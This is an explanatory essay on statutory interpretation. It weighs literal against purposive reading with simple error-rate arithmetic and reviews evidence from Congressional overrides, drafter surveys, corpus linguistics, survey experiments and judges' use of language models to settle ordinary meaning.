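Suppose, for illustration, that the words misfire in 2 percent of cases and that the two kinds of error are equally harmful. The judge spots 80 percent of misfires and wrongly sees a misfire in 5 percent of the other cases. If she departs from the words whenever she sees a misfire, she corrects a real one in 1.6 percent of all cases (0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016) and introduces an error in 4.9 percent (0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049), so she does better by always applying the words.

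Now suppose she departs from the text only when the misfire is glaring, roughly as under the absurdity doctrine. She spots only half of the misfires, but wrongly sees one in just 0.5 percent of the other cases. The left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.0049, so the exception does more good than harm. In a thousand cases, she would make the following errors.

| What the judge does | Misfires she leaves in place | Sound results she overrides | Total errors |
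|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies the words | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Departs whenever she sees a misfire | 4 | 49 | 53 |
| Departs only for glaring misfires | 10 | about 5 | about 15 |

The judge in the middle row is right about most cases but still does badly, because misfires are rare and even a low rate of false alarms across 980 sound cases produces many errors. Only 16 of her 65 departures are correct, while a judge who waits for glaring cases is right in about 10 of 15. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

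The exception would lose its advantage, though, if wrong departures rose from 5 in a thousand cases to just over 10. Judges can easily differ about what is glaring, as Easterbrook and Posner did over whether the LSD sentences were absurd. The result can also change if one kind of error is worse than the other. With the original numbers, the judge who departs whenever she sees a misfire comes out ahead if leaving a misfire in place is more than about three times as bad as a wrong departure. Punishing a surgeon for saving a life may well be that much worse than letting off someone who really was brawling in the street.

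Vermeule would add the cost of checking whether a statute has misfired. If judges may correct misfires, lawyers will argue about purpose in many cases where the words turn out to be fine. In the example, the exception for glaring cases saves, on average per case, about half a percent of the cost of one error, so it is worth having only if checking the average case costs less than that.

### What nobody has measured

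Nobody has good figures for any of the five quantities. Even the share of misfires depends on which cases one counts. It is presumably tiny among everyday applications, since officials apply most statutes to most people without a dispute, but the cases that reach an appeals court are a small and unrepresentative selection. If the words misfired in 20 percent of those, the judge who spots 80 percent of misfires and has a 5 percent rate of false alarms would do much better by departing from the text, because she would depart rightly in 16 percent of cases and wrongly in 4 percent. But hard cases should also produce more false alarms, and at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, right and wrong departures would be equally common.

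Researchers can't measure how often judges are right about a statute's purpose, because there is no independent list of correct answers. When two judges disagree about purpose, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The harms from different errors are also hard to compare. A literal reading that defeats the statute's purpose may send someone to prison, while a mistaken departure from the text may undo a legislative bargain that textualists want to protect.

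There is better evidence on two narrower matters, how often Congress corrects the courts and how the people who draft statutes say they work.

### How often Congress corrects the courts

An error does less harm if it does not last. Congress can override a court's reading of a statute by passing a new law, and Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, tried to find every time it did so. They searched committee reports and then used a legal database to trace what had happened to each Supreme Court decision from 1964 to 2010. They counted a new statute as an override if it rejected the Court's holding or would have changed the result in that case or in later ones. They found 286 overrides of 275 decisions and are sure they missed a few. Half came within about four and a half years of the decision.

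One of these overrides followed a famous literal reading of the Endangered Species Act. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the act barred the completion of a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because the dam threatened the snail darter, a small fish. Congress amended the act that year and, when the amendment failed to save the dam, passed another law exempting it. The episode is a strong example for defenders of literal reading, since the Court applied the words and Congress made the exception.

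Congress rarely makes such corrections. According to Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?*, studies typically put the share of the Court's statutory decisions that Congress overrides below 10 percent, "perhaps much lower". Christiansen and Eskridge counted 104 overrides in the 1990s but only 28 in the following decade. An earlier study by the law professor Richard Hasen dated the decline to 1991 and, according to Election Law Blog, suggested that growing polarisation between the parties had caused it. Christiansen and Eskridge answer that the 1990s were polarised too and still produced the most overrides. They put more weight on Congress's shift after 2000 towards terrorism, taxes and spending, where courts play a smaller part. They expected overrides to recover eventually, but in 2020 The Intercept still described overriding as a tool that had "fallen by the wayside".

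The count does not show how often the Court was wrong. Most overrides updated an old policy instead of correcting a mistake, and Congress may leave a decision alone because it approves, does not know about the decision or cannot agree on a replacement. A more useful finding is that Congress was more likely to override decisions that relied on plain meaning, especially where strong legislative history pointed the other way. A purposivist can take this as evidence that literal readings go wrong, and a textualist as evidence that Congress repairs them when they do. Both may be right, and Christiansen and Eskridge do not claim that the relationship is causal. Congress's corrections affect the test only if they repair one kind of error more often than the other. If Congress repaired both equally, both would do less harm, but the comparison between them would stay the same.

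Correction also tends to come too late for the person who lost. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tyre plant, sued because the company had paid her less than men for years. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that she had complained too late. Congress overrode the decision in 2009 with the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, but the act did not restore her award.

Other people cannot count on Congress to override decisions that hurt them. Christiansen and Eskridge found that very few overrides helped the poor or prisoners, compared with the many that helped businesses, state governments, women or prosecutors. A 1996 statute that overrode fourteen decisions made it harder for prisoners to challenge their convictions in federal court, though most of those decisions had already made it hard. Averaging the harm from literal errors hides this difference. An error may last a few years if it hurts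 a federal agency with supporters in Congress, but it is probably permanent if it hurts a prisoner. Christiansen and Eskridge therefore propose that courts resolve close cases in favour of interests that the legislative process represents poorly. This poor representation justifies lenity better than the expectation that defendants have read the statute.

### How drafters say they work

Some textualists hope that strict reading will improve how statutes are drafted. Scalia and Garner argued in their handbook that if courts always give a repeated word the same meaning, competent drafters will use words consistently. If so, literal reading would make unintended results rarer over time.

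Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, report evidence against this. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, they interviewed 137 congressional staff, nearly all of them lawyers who draft legislation, and asked each 171 questions. The sample came from 26 committees and the professional drafting offices of both chambers, and the two parties had almost equal numbers. It covered about a fifth of the roughly 650 people in such jobs. But the respondents were volunteers and tended to be older than a comparison group and to have attended higher-ranked law schools.

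More than 93 percent of the congressional drafters surveyed agreed that a word should mean the same thing throughout a statute, but many explained that it often does not, because different committees write different parts of a large bill and hardly talk to one another. Three quarters said that bills combining many subjects are less likely to be consistent. Judges cannot remove these obstacles by insisting on consistency. Bressman and Gluck, in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Part II, conclude that personnel, structure and procedure shape how Congress drafts more than judicial rules do.

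The survey also casts doubt on some of the tools judges use to interpret statutes. More than half of the respondents said they never or rarely use dictionaries when drafting. Courts presume that Congress does not repeat itself, and the plurality in *Yates* relied on this presumption in ruling for the fisherman. Most drafters knew of this presumption, but 18 percent said it rarely applies and 45 percent said it applies only sometimes. One described a bill covering "medical service providers", to which the drafters had to add "hospitals" to satisfy an interested group. A court could infer from the addition that hospitals are not medical service providers, which is the opposite of what everyone wanted.

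A judge who keeps to the text can therefore make errors that the simple test leaves out, because she must work out what the text means before applying it. Textualists can fairly reply that they are looking for what a reasonable reader would understand, and that readers may use dictionaries even if drafters don't. But if they make that reply, they give up the claim that these tools reveal what Congress was doing.

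The drafters thought much better of legislative history. *Inside Agency Statutory Interpretation* reports that 92 percent of those surveyed favoured its use by courts, against roughly 70 percent for the canons. It also describes a similar survey of officials who draft agency rules, in which 76 percent said they used legislative history in interpretation and 39 percent said they used dictionaries. Manning (2015) found the congressional survey illuminating but concluded that it does not remove the basic doubts about legislative intent.

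He is right that a survey about general habits cannot show what Congress meant by a particular clause. Congressional staff also have an obvious reason to recommend material they write themselves. And the survey measured drafters, but the test depends on judges, who may misread committee reports even if the reports are honest and informative.

Almost all the respondents also said that the need for consensus leaves statutes ambiguous, and 77 percent said that uncertainty about the best answer does too. So a court that finds a gap in a statute should not assume that nobody noticed it.

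### Whether an agency would do better

Sunstein and Vermeule's question can also lead to the conclusion that an agency should decide instead of a judge. An agency that has run a programme for decades may recognise more of the cases where a statute misfires than a court would, and less often see a misfire where there is none. Christiansen and Eskridge's findings offer some support for this. Congress was much more likely to override the Court when the Court had rejected an agency's reading. Federal agencies played a noticeable part in about 70 percent of the overrides, and their view prevailed in three quarters of those.

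But agencies may win in Congress because they lobby well or because the current Congress agrees with them, and neither would show that they understand an old statute better. Agencies also have an interest in their own power, as the tariff case showed about the executive branch in general.

The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* deference to agencies partly because it considered the doctrine unworkable. Gluck (2025) argues that the Court itself was to blame because it had never set up a predictable ranking of its interpretive rules or treated them as binding precedents.

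Her point is also a problem for Vermeule. Schauer defended plain meaning as a "second-best coordinating device" (quoted in Gluck and Bressman) that judges can agree on even when they disagree about policy. That benefit, and much of the saving in time and money, depends on most judges adopting the same method. As long as some judges read committee reports, careful lawyers will keep searching those reports for every case.

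### Assumptions about judges

Under the test, the judge should apply the words if the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. If the rate were 1 percent and nothing else changed, she should depart from them, by 0.016 to 0.0098. People have no data for choosing between these rates, and will pick the lower one if they trust judges and the higher one if they don't. In his response, *Reply*, Richard Posner objected that Sunstein and Vermeule demanded rigorous evidence from others but offered none for their own praise of formalism, which here means close adherence to the text. He added that they suggested no feasible way to study the matter better.

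The objection counts more against Vermeule's book than against the joint article. In the article, Sunstein and Vermeule argued that the choice of method should depend on what institutions can do, but they did not choose a method. In the book, Vermeule does choose. He argues that when a method's benefits are unknown and its burdens are certain, judges should use the less burdensome method.

But not knowing how often judges are right doesn't mean they are usually wrong. Literal reading can also be expensive to litigate. Lawyers took the word "use" in the gun statute to the Supreme Court three times. Vermeule's argument is strongest against long searches through committee records, which are expensive and may not help. It is much weaker against an exception for obviously absurd results, because a judge can see what is wrong with punishing the surgeon without reading any committee reports.

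## Measuring ordinary meaning with text corpora and surveys

Ordinary meaning looks easier to check than a statute's purpose, since it is supposed to be a fact about how people understand words. According to *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*, a 2021 search of American case law found the phrase in some 223,000 cases. Judges have mostly relied on dictionaries and their own feel for English, and as Smith's case showed, they can disagree sharply about a short, common word. Some lawyers and linguists now try to measure how people understand words by searching large collections of text or surveying them, and a few judges have tried asking chatbots.

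### What a corpus is

A corpus is a large, searchable collection of text that people produced for their own reasons, such as news reports, novels or transcribed conversations. Linguists mainly look at its concordance lines and collocates. A *concordance line* is a line of running text with the search word in the middle. A researcher can stack hundreds of these lines and judge what the word means in each. A *collocate* is a word that tends to occur near the search word. The collocates of "vehicle" in recent American news, for example, include "electric", "motor", "traffic" and "fuel".

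*Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2018), by Thomas Lee and Stephen Mouritsen, makes the best-known argument for using these tools in court. Lee was then a justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and Mouritsen was a lawyer. They tried the method on Hart's rule against vehicles in the park, using a corpus of 5.2 billion words from online newspapers and magazines since 2010. Of the 100 random lines they read containing "vehicle", 91 referred to cars. One line mentioned a bus, one an ambulance and one a jet ski, but none mentioned a bicycle or an airplane.

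### Searching for "carry a firearm"

Their main legal example involves the gun statute from Smith's case, which also covers anyone who "carries" a firearm in connection with a drug crime. In *Muscarello v. U.S.* (1998), police had found a handgun locked in the glove compartment of a truck that Frank Muscarello was using to transport marijuana for sale. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that he was carrying it. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Ginsburg, dissenting with Rehnquist, Scalia and Souter, thought "carries a firearm" meant bearing a gun ready to use as a weapon. Both sides said they were following ordinary English.

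Justice Breyer, who wrote for the majority, ran a rough search of newspaper databases for sentences that contained forms of "carry", "weapon" and "vehicle". He reported that perhaps more than a third of them meant carrying a gun in a car. Ginsburg asked what the other two thirds meant.

Lee and Mouritsen began with the collocates of "carry". These were not much help by themselves because the verb has several senses (mosquitoes carry viruses and crimes carry penalties), but they showed which words for guns often go with it. Lee and Mouritsen then searched for "carry" in all its forms within a few words of "firearm". Most results referred to this statute or similar ones, so they were poor evidence of everyday speech. Lee and Mouritsen therefore added "gun", "pistol", "handgun" and "rifle", which people use more often outside legal writing. Then they read every line and sorted it by where the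 gun was, using clues such as a mention of a holster.

In 104 of the 271 lines from the news corpus, someone had the gun on their person, and in 5 it was in a car. The remaining 162 were unclear or used "carry" in another sense. A historical corpus of American English yielded only 28 lines, 18 with the gun on the person and 2 with it in a car.

In about 95 percent of the news lines that could be assigned to one sense or the other, the person was carrying the gun on their body. Breyer's estimate was very different, probably in large part because he searched only for sentences that mentioned a vehicle, which were bound to include more guns in cars.

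Lee and Mouritsen conclude that the data tend to support Ginsburg, but not that they settle the case. People may think of carrying a gun in a pocket and carrying one in a car as two senses of "carry", or as two ways of doing the same thing. In the second case, the rarer way still counts as carrying. Counting uses cannot show which view people take.

### Corpora in court

Lee had already used the method as a judge. In *State v. Rasabout* (2015), the Utah Supreme Court had to decide whether a man who fires several shots "discharges" a firearm once or once per shot. Lee searched a corpus and found that people mostly use the phrase for a single shot. This narrower reading was harsher for the defendant because it made each shot a separate crime.

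The majority reached the same result but objected to Lee's research. They thought it required expert testimony, that judges should not do it on their own initiative, and that rival experts would make cases slower and more expensive. Lee answered that judges interpret language anyway, and that he was only proposing to use "a calculator instead of doing it in our heads".

Anyone can repeat a corpus search and get much the same results, but careful judges may still draw opposite conclusions from them, as they did in *People v. Harris* (2016). A Michigan law restricts the use of "information" that police officers provide under threat of losing their jobs, and the state's supreme court had to decide whether lies count as information. The majority noted that people in the corpus call information either accurate or inaccurate, so the word could cover both. Justice Stephen Markman also consulted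 the corpus, but he argued that people who use the word without an adjective nearly always mean something true.

Federal judges have used corpora less often. In 2018 Justice Thomas noted in a dissent that the phrase "expectation of privacy" does not appear in several collections of early American texts. The Supreme Court received a different kind of linguistic evidence in the 2025 gun kit case. According to *Kevin Tobia*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, the majority cited a brief in which Tobia, a law professor, argued that the word "firearm" in the statute includes such kits. Thomas complained that the majority was "drawing heavily" on the brief.

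### Common uses and ordinary ones

Critics object that a word's most common use is not its only ordinary one. In *(Mis)judging Ordinary Meaning*, Klapper calls this confusion a "frequency fallacy". News reports mention cars more often than cement mixers partly because there are more cars, but a cement mixer is still a vehicle.

Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, uses Grice's account of conversation to give another reason why a corpus will contain few sentences that call a shark a fish or a penguin a bird, even though people know that they are. Speakers usually avoid a general word when they mean an unusual member of the group. Someone who sees a shark in the water says "shark", and someone pointing at a penguin is unlikely to say "Look at that bird!"

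Lee and Mouritsen reply that the most frequent sense is probably the one that first comes to mind. If courts care about fair notice, they may have good reason to adopt that sense, even if people would accept a broader one on reflection. This argument is reasonable for Muscarello, who faced five extra years in prison, but weaker for the cement mixer, because a driver who took one past the sign could hardly claim to be surprised by a fine. Lee and Mouritsen accept that the most common sense may not be decisive when the rarer use is an unusual example of the same thing, as a dodo is an unusual bird. They also treat the corpus as a last resort, for cases in which courts cannot use the statute's structure and context to choose between two senses of a word.

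### New things and old texts

A corpus has a more basic limitation when the case involves something new. Imagine that a court wants to know whether the 1960 ban on vehicles covers an electric scooter. It reads a thousand uses of "vehicle" from that period and finds no electric scooters, because nobody was writing about them. Let *N* be the finding that none appear. Then

*P(N | the word covers scooters) = P(N | the word does not cover scooters) ≈ 1*

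Evidence that is equally likely under either reading of the statute gives the court no reason to change its mind, whether it reads a thousand lines of corpus text or a million.

Lee and Mouritsen found no instance of "vehicle" referring to an airplane, either in recent news or in texts from the 1910s and 1920s, the period of the stolen airplane case. They wondered whether airplane was "even a possible sense" of the word. People were already writing about airplanes in 1919, so the absence gives a little support to Holmes's reading of the statute. But most people Tobia surveyed said that an airplane is a vehicle, despite the lack of examples in the recent news corpus. Tobia uses the term "Nonappearance Fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a use missing from a corpus is not part of a word's ordinary meaning.

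Some unforeseen cases involve things that already existed when the statute was passed. There were ministers in 1885, so a researcher can look up whether people then described a minister's work as "labor or service", as Listwa did with the congressional debates. The objection is strongest in cases about inventions like bump stocks and gun kits, where judges also most need help.

Lee and Mouritsen propose a method for things that are missing from the corpus. A researcher can list the features of the things people call by the word, then check whether the new thing has them. Their example is the golf cart, which may qualify as an automobile if the features are a motor, a steering wheel, wheels and seats, but may not if they include regular use on paved roads or a state licence. An electric scooter has a motor and wheels but usually no seat. Someone still has to decide which features matter, which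 is very close to the choice that Hart thought judges could not avoid.

### Testing the tools on people

Surveys avoid part of this problem because researchers can ask people about very recent inventions. Tobia used surveys to test whether dictionaries and corpora lead readers to the meaning people actually give a word.

In Tobia's first experiment, 206 people recruited online judged ten things, such as a bus, a bicycle and an airplane. One group said whether each was a vehicle. Tobia hid the word "vehicle" from the other two groups so that they would not rely on what they already knew about vehicles. They said whether each thing was an "ailac", a made-up word. One of these groups read a dictionary definition of "vehicle", and the other read a list of its collocates and nine concordance lines, all with "ailac" in place of "vehicle".

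Tobia then extended the list to 25 things and gave it to 201 laypeople, 232 law students and 96 American judges. In a last experiment, 2,835 people each judged whether 25 things fit one of ten words, including "carry", "labor" and "tangible object".

The judges, students and laypeople gave very similar answers. Those who used the dictionary definition tended to include too much, such as roller skates and baby carriers, while those who used corpus data included too little. Every judge whom Tobia simply asked said that a bus was a vehicle, but only 68 percent of the judges with corpus data did. A further experiment suggested why. Corpus users' answers closely matched people's ratings of what is *typically* a vehicle, while dictionary users' answers matched ratings of what is *technically* one.

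Tobia's longer list also included Fuller's memorial, described as a Second World War truck that no longer runs. People split roughly evenly over whether the truck was a vehicle, and over whether a wooden canoe was one. The word "vehicle" may have no ordinary meaning that either includes or excludes such things.

To calculate error rates, Tobia had to decide how many people must call something a vehicle before it counts as one. With a cutoff of 50 percent, a bus counts, so the 32 percent of judges who excluded it based on the corpus data were wrong. He averaged these errors over every item on the list and repeated the calculation with stricter cutoffs.

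| Who judged what | Corpus, 50% cutoff | Dictionary, 50% cutoff | Corpus, 90% cutoff | Dictionary, 90% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, "vehicle" | 30.3% | 29.9% | 20.5% | 50.8% |
| Law students, "vehicle" | 27.8% | 28.6% | 22.6% | 46.0% |
| Laypeople, "vehicle" | 32.5% | 33.8% | 18.4% | 49.9% |
| Laypeople, ten words | 41.9% | 34.2% | 39.5% | 41.3% |

Tobia gives the usual error rate as 20 to 35 percent, but most users got the hardest questions wrong. With a 50 percent cutoff, for instance, about 81 percent of judges with corpus data were wrong about airplanes.

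The cutoff affects which tool looks better. With a 90 percent cutoff, fewer things count as vehicles, so the corpus does better on "vehicle" and the dictionary does much worse. The cutoff a court should use depends on what the law is for, so no survey can determine it. A judge worried about fair warning in a criminal case might reasonably want a high cutoff.

### What the surveys leave open

As Tobia says, these error rates do not estimate how often real judges go wrong. A judge who opens a dictionary already knows what a vehicle is and can ignore a definition that seems to include baby carriers. Tobia's corpus users also had only nine example sentences, whereas Lee and Mouritsen read a hundred for "vehicle" and 271 for "carry". More sentences might have helped with buses, but not with airplanes, which never appeared.

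Others question whether survey answers are the right measure of ordinary meaning. Neal Goldfarb, whose response Tobia discusses, argues that by "ordinary meaning" courts sometimes mean how people ordinarily *use* a word, which a survey of how they understand it does not test. Thorne (2022) objects that surveys of judges and law students bring in a legal perspective. This objection has little force against Tobia's results, since laypeople gave much the same answers.

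*Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes a growing body of work that surveys ordinary people to see whether textualist judges got the "right answer". Some textualists can reject that test. Easterbrook, for example, relies on a skilled reader rather than the average person, so an online survey would not bind him. But textualists who reject the test on this ground are treating ordinary meaning as partly an ideal that judges construct, so they cannot also present it as a plain fact about the public.

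To interpret a statute from 1960, researchers can survey people alive now about electric scooters, or they can search a corpus from 1960, whose speakers had never seen one. Tobia, Egbert and Lee (2023), in *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, recommend that textualists sometimes combine both methods with traditional tools such as dictionaries and canons. A leading critic of legal corpus work and its leading judicial advocate co-wrote the paper. Combining the methods should catch some errors that one alone would miss, but it cannot show what people in 1960 would have said about the scooter.

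### Whether ordinary readers use the canons

Whether an airplane is a vehicle is also a different question from whether a rule about vehicles covers it. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse studied which of the linguistic canons judges use match how ordinary people read rules. They gave about 4,500 people in the United States, along with some law students, short scenarios that met the conditions for applying particular canons. Other experiments test what people do when a rule's words and purpose conflict.

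The survey answers supported many of the traditional canons. They also revealed habits that courts have not recognised as canons, such as limiting words like "all" and "any" to what the context makes relevant. Tobia and colleagues conclude that ordinary people are intuitively anti-literal when they read rules. This gives some support to Kavanaugh's complaint about literal reading in *Bostock*. If readers in 1885 had the same habit, it would also have helped Brewer, who conceded too quickly that the case fell within the letter of the labour act. But a general tendency to narrow broad words does not show how far readers would narrow a particular one.

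*Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* uses survey results to challenge the claim that textualism promotes fair notice. People often assume that a word in a statute has a technical legal meaning, even if they do not know what it is. People who assume this have little reason to rely on the word's everyday meaning, so a court that enforces that meaning may not be protecting their expectations.

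## Asking language models what words ordinarily mean

Chief Justice Roberts once suggested at oral argument that the best way to settle ordinary meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English (quoted in Purushothama, Min and colleagues, *Prompting from the bench*, 2025). Judges rarely have the time or money for a poll, but they can get an answer from a chatbot in seconds. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Because that text includes a great deal of everyday writing, a few judges have begun asking chatbots what words mean.

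### A trampoline and an insurance policy

James Snell sank a trampoline into a family's yard, with a retaining wall below ground and a decorative wooden cap. He was later sued over a child's injury and asked his insurer to cover the lawsuit. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, ruled against him without deciding what "landscaping" meant, because he had denied in his insurance application that he built recreational equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy.

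Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the meaning of "landscaping" before the court settled on that ground. The dictionaries did not make clear whether the work had to involve plants or serve a decorative purpose. Photographs of the trampoline made him feel that it was not landscaping, but he could not explain the feeling and distrusted it. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The answer included paths and fences, and changes made "for aesthetic or practical purposes". They also asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was yes, and Bard's was that it depended on the definition.

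Newsom is a textualist, and he applies the same ordinary-meaning rule to insurance policies as to statutes. His main argument was that models are trained on hundreds of billions of words, from novels to comment threads, and so can predict how ordinary people use a word. They can also use context to distinguish a baseball bat from the animal. Anyone can use them cheaply, and a judge can publish both the question and the answer, whereas judges seldom explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. He thought surveys impractical and noted the criticism that people who compile corpora have too much discretion over what goes in. But the companies that train models also choose their text, and they usually reveal less about it than corpus compilers do.

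He also warned that models sometimes invent facts, that they may underrepresent people who write little online, and that lawyers might try different questions until they get the answer they want. He didn't think these problems ruled out using models, because he proposed them only as one aid alongside dictionaries and canons. He advised judges to try several prompts (the questions or instructions a user types), put them to more than one model, and report all the results.

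Newsom came to regret asking language models about the trampoline. He decided that judges should use a model as they use a dictionary, to learn what a word generally means, and then apply that meaning to the facts without the model's help. This is prudent, but it doesn't settle unforeseen cases. A judge who asks for the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" will get something like a definition, and must still decide whether an electric scooter fits it.

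### Physical restraint and a hot car

Newsom tried again in September 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*. According to Taylor English's *Remedial Language Arts*, Deleon had robbed a convenience-store cashier at gunpoint without touching the cashier. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Precedent obliged the court to apply the increase, though all three judges thought the full court should reconsider that precedent.

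Newsom (2024) knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its ordinary meaning, ten times each. The thirty answers varied in length and examples, but all described bodily contact or the use of a physical object such as handcuffs. That matched the meaning he got by combining dictionary definitions of the two words, and it favoured Deleon.

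Claude's slightly different answers to the same question had worried Newsom. The likely cause is a setting called temperature, which controls how readily a model chooses less probable words. Miller, in *Extraordinary Meaning*, asked an OpenAI model to define "landscaping" at several temperatures. At the lowest, two answers were nearly identical, while at the highest the answer began sensibly and then turned into gibberish. Newsom concluded that small variations were harmless and even resembled the way people talk. But he used the same wording all thirty times, so his experiment could not show whether a different wording would have changed the substance of the answers.

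In *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges on the D.C. Court of Appeals used ChatGPT to ask about common knowledge instead of word meanings. Niya Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for over an hour on a day that reached 98°F. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, but the appeals court reversed two to one because nobody had proved how hot the car was, and an animal control officer had testified that the dog did not look distressed.

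Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DC Court of Appeals Weighs In on Use of Large Language Models*, he asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes in 98-degree heat would, beyond a reasonable doubt, create a strong likelihood of harm, and its answer was yes. Law360's *District Of Columbia Judges Debate AI In Opinion Nixing Animal Cruelty Conviction* (2025) reported that he also noted ChatGPT could distinguish this from leaving a dog outside on a cold day.

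The majority replied with its own ChatGPT query. The court had once held that prosecutors failed to prove that a ten-year-old Dodge was worth at least $1,000, but ChatGPT valued a similar car at $3,000 to $5,000. The majority and Deahl both doubted that ChatGPT was a good proxy for common knowledge. Deahl's question, as Greenberg Traurig reports it, also left out the shade and the four partly open windows, which were among the majority's main reasons for doubt, so even a good model could not have taken them into account.

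### Hoffman and Arbel, and their critics

Newsom drew on *Generative Interpretation* (2024), in which David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel proposed using language models to read contracts. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Hoffman and Arbel argue that a model only has to be harder to misuse than alternatives such as dictionaries, not perfectly accurate. Hoffman and Arbel also suggested asking how confident a model is, since low confidence may mean the text is ambiguous. They tried the method on five contract disputes and tested its stability with 20 machine-written paraphrases.

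Jonathan Choi took the same five disputes and had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each. The probabilities that models gave to the competing readings varied considerably with the paraphrase. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which defends the use of models, objects that Choi reports how much the probabilities varied but not how often the favoured reading changed. The objection is fair because a model that is 70 percent confident in a reading under one paraphrase and 95 percent confident under another still favours the same reading. The article adds that courts can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when to be sceptical.

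Brandon Waldon and colleagues reworded Newsom's two questions to get the opposite answers, and small edits were enough. An advocate could evidently do the same. But a deliberate search for bad wordings does not show how often an honest judge would use one by accident.

### Nine wordings of one question

Purushothama, Waldon and colleagues measured how often the verdict changes, using 138 short, invented insurance disputes based on real policies. In one, Steve's car insurance covers damage to the car's "accessories", and an accident breaks his GPS device. Waldon and colleagues had earlier put these disputes to 1,338 native English speakers in the United States, about 30 for each dispute, who could answer yes, no or "can't decide".

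The new study put the same disputes to GPT-4 and to 14 open models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers included some open models that had been trained only to predict text, because Newsom's argument depends on what a model learns from large amounts of raw text. The other open models had also been trained to follow instructions. The researchers asked how ordinary speakers would understand the disputed word, using nine different endings to the question that should not change the answer.

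The table shows how often each wording led a model to a different verdict from the one it gave for most wordings of the same dispute. The percentages come from the study's counts for all 15 models.

| Ending of the question | Verdicts against the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
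| Option A: not covered. Option B: covered. | 24% |
| Option A: covered. Option B: not covered. | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

A model gave the same verdict for all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 disputes. This is a strict test, since a single differing answer fails it. Overall, 32 percent of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on the same dispute, compared with about 36 percent if each answer were a coin toss. GPT-4 did much better, at 18 percent, and gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

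This is partly because some models favoured one answer regardless of the dispute. With the plainest wording, six of the fifteen models gave the same verdict in at least 127 disputes. A model that always answers "yes" will side with John when asked whether the policy covers him, and against him when asked whether it does not. Some of the wordings were also unnatural. Few judges would ask whether someone disagrees that John is not covered. People find such questions confusing too, and the study had no human answers to the reworded versions for comparison. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time.

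The models matched people moderately well at best. With the plainest wording, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60 percent of the variation in the share of people who thought the policy covered the loss. They predicted the majority's view in 83 percent of disputes, whereas always answering "covered" would be right in 61 percent. The 83 percent is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between yes and no. The best open model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), accounted for 52 percent of the variation and predicted the majority's view in 79 percent of disputes. Every other model accounted for 27 percent of the variation or less.

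In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint to dip her work in. The tub cracks, and the paint ruins her floor and walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of "water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 percent of people did. The question was about the phrase "internal source", which fits a bathtub well enough, but most people presumably rejected coverage because paint is not water. Insurers are unlikely to have had paint-filled bathtubs in mind, so a judge might want help with a case like this.

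Purushothama and colleagues think a tool that is wrong about one time in six defeats its purpose. Eric Martínez got similar figures from different material but drew a more favourable conclusion. He used disputes over ordinary meaning that American courts had already decided, and found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 percent of them. In *Traditional and Computational Canons* he concludes that models predict linguistic consensus about as well as judges using canons and dictionaries. This supports Hoffman and Arbel's view that a model should be compared with the alternatives. But a model about as accurate as the judge helps her only if it makes different mistakes.

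### What people say about words and how they use them

In his main argument, Newsom assumes that when someone asks a model what a word means, its answer reflects all the uses it learned from, much as a corpus researcher's conclusion reflects the lines she has read. Purushothama and colleagues doubt this because the training text also contains dictionary entries, textbooks and online arguments about usage. Such material answers questions like "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?", so the most probable reply is a definition like the ones people have already written. A model could use "landscaping" just as people do and still repeat what people say about the word when asked what it means.

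The answers in *Snell* fit this suspicion. Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia's definition, any activity that "modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT's answer included "altering the visible features of an area of land", and Bard's used nearly the same words. The OpenAI model that Miller queried began instead with making land more attractive, adding ornamental features and planting trees, which is close to the Oxford dictionary definition that Newsom had already looked up. A trampoline pit fits easily within Wikipedia's definition but less clearly within Oxford's.

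The resemblance is not proof, since an accurate definition might use similar words anyway. But a judge who thinks she has consulted billions of ordinary sentences may only have received a paraphrase of a source in the lawyers' briefs, and would then be counting the same evidence twice. The model's answer would also share the faults of definitions, which led readers in Tobia's experiments to count roller skates as vehicles.

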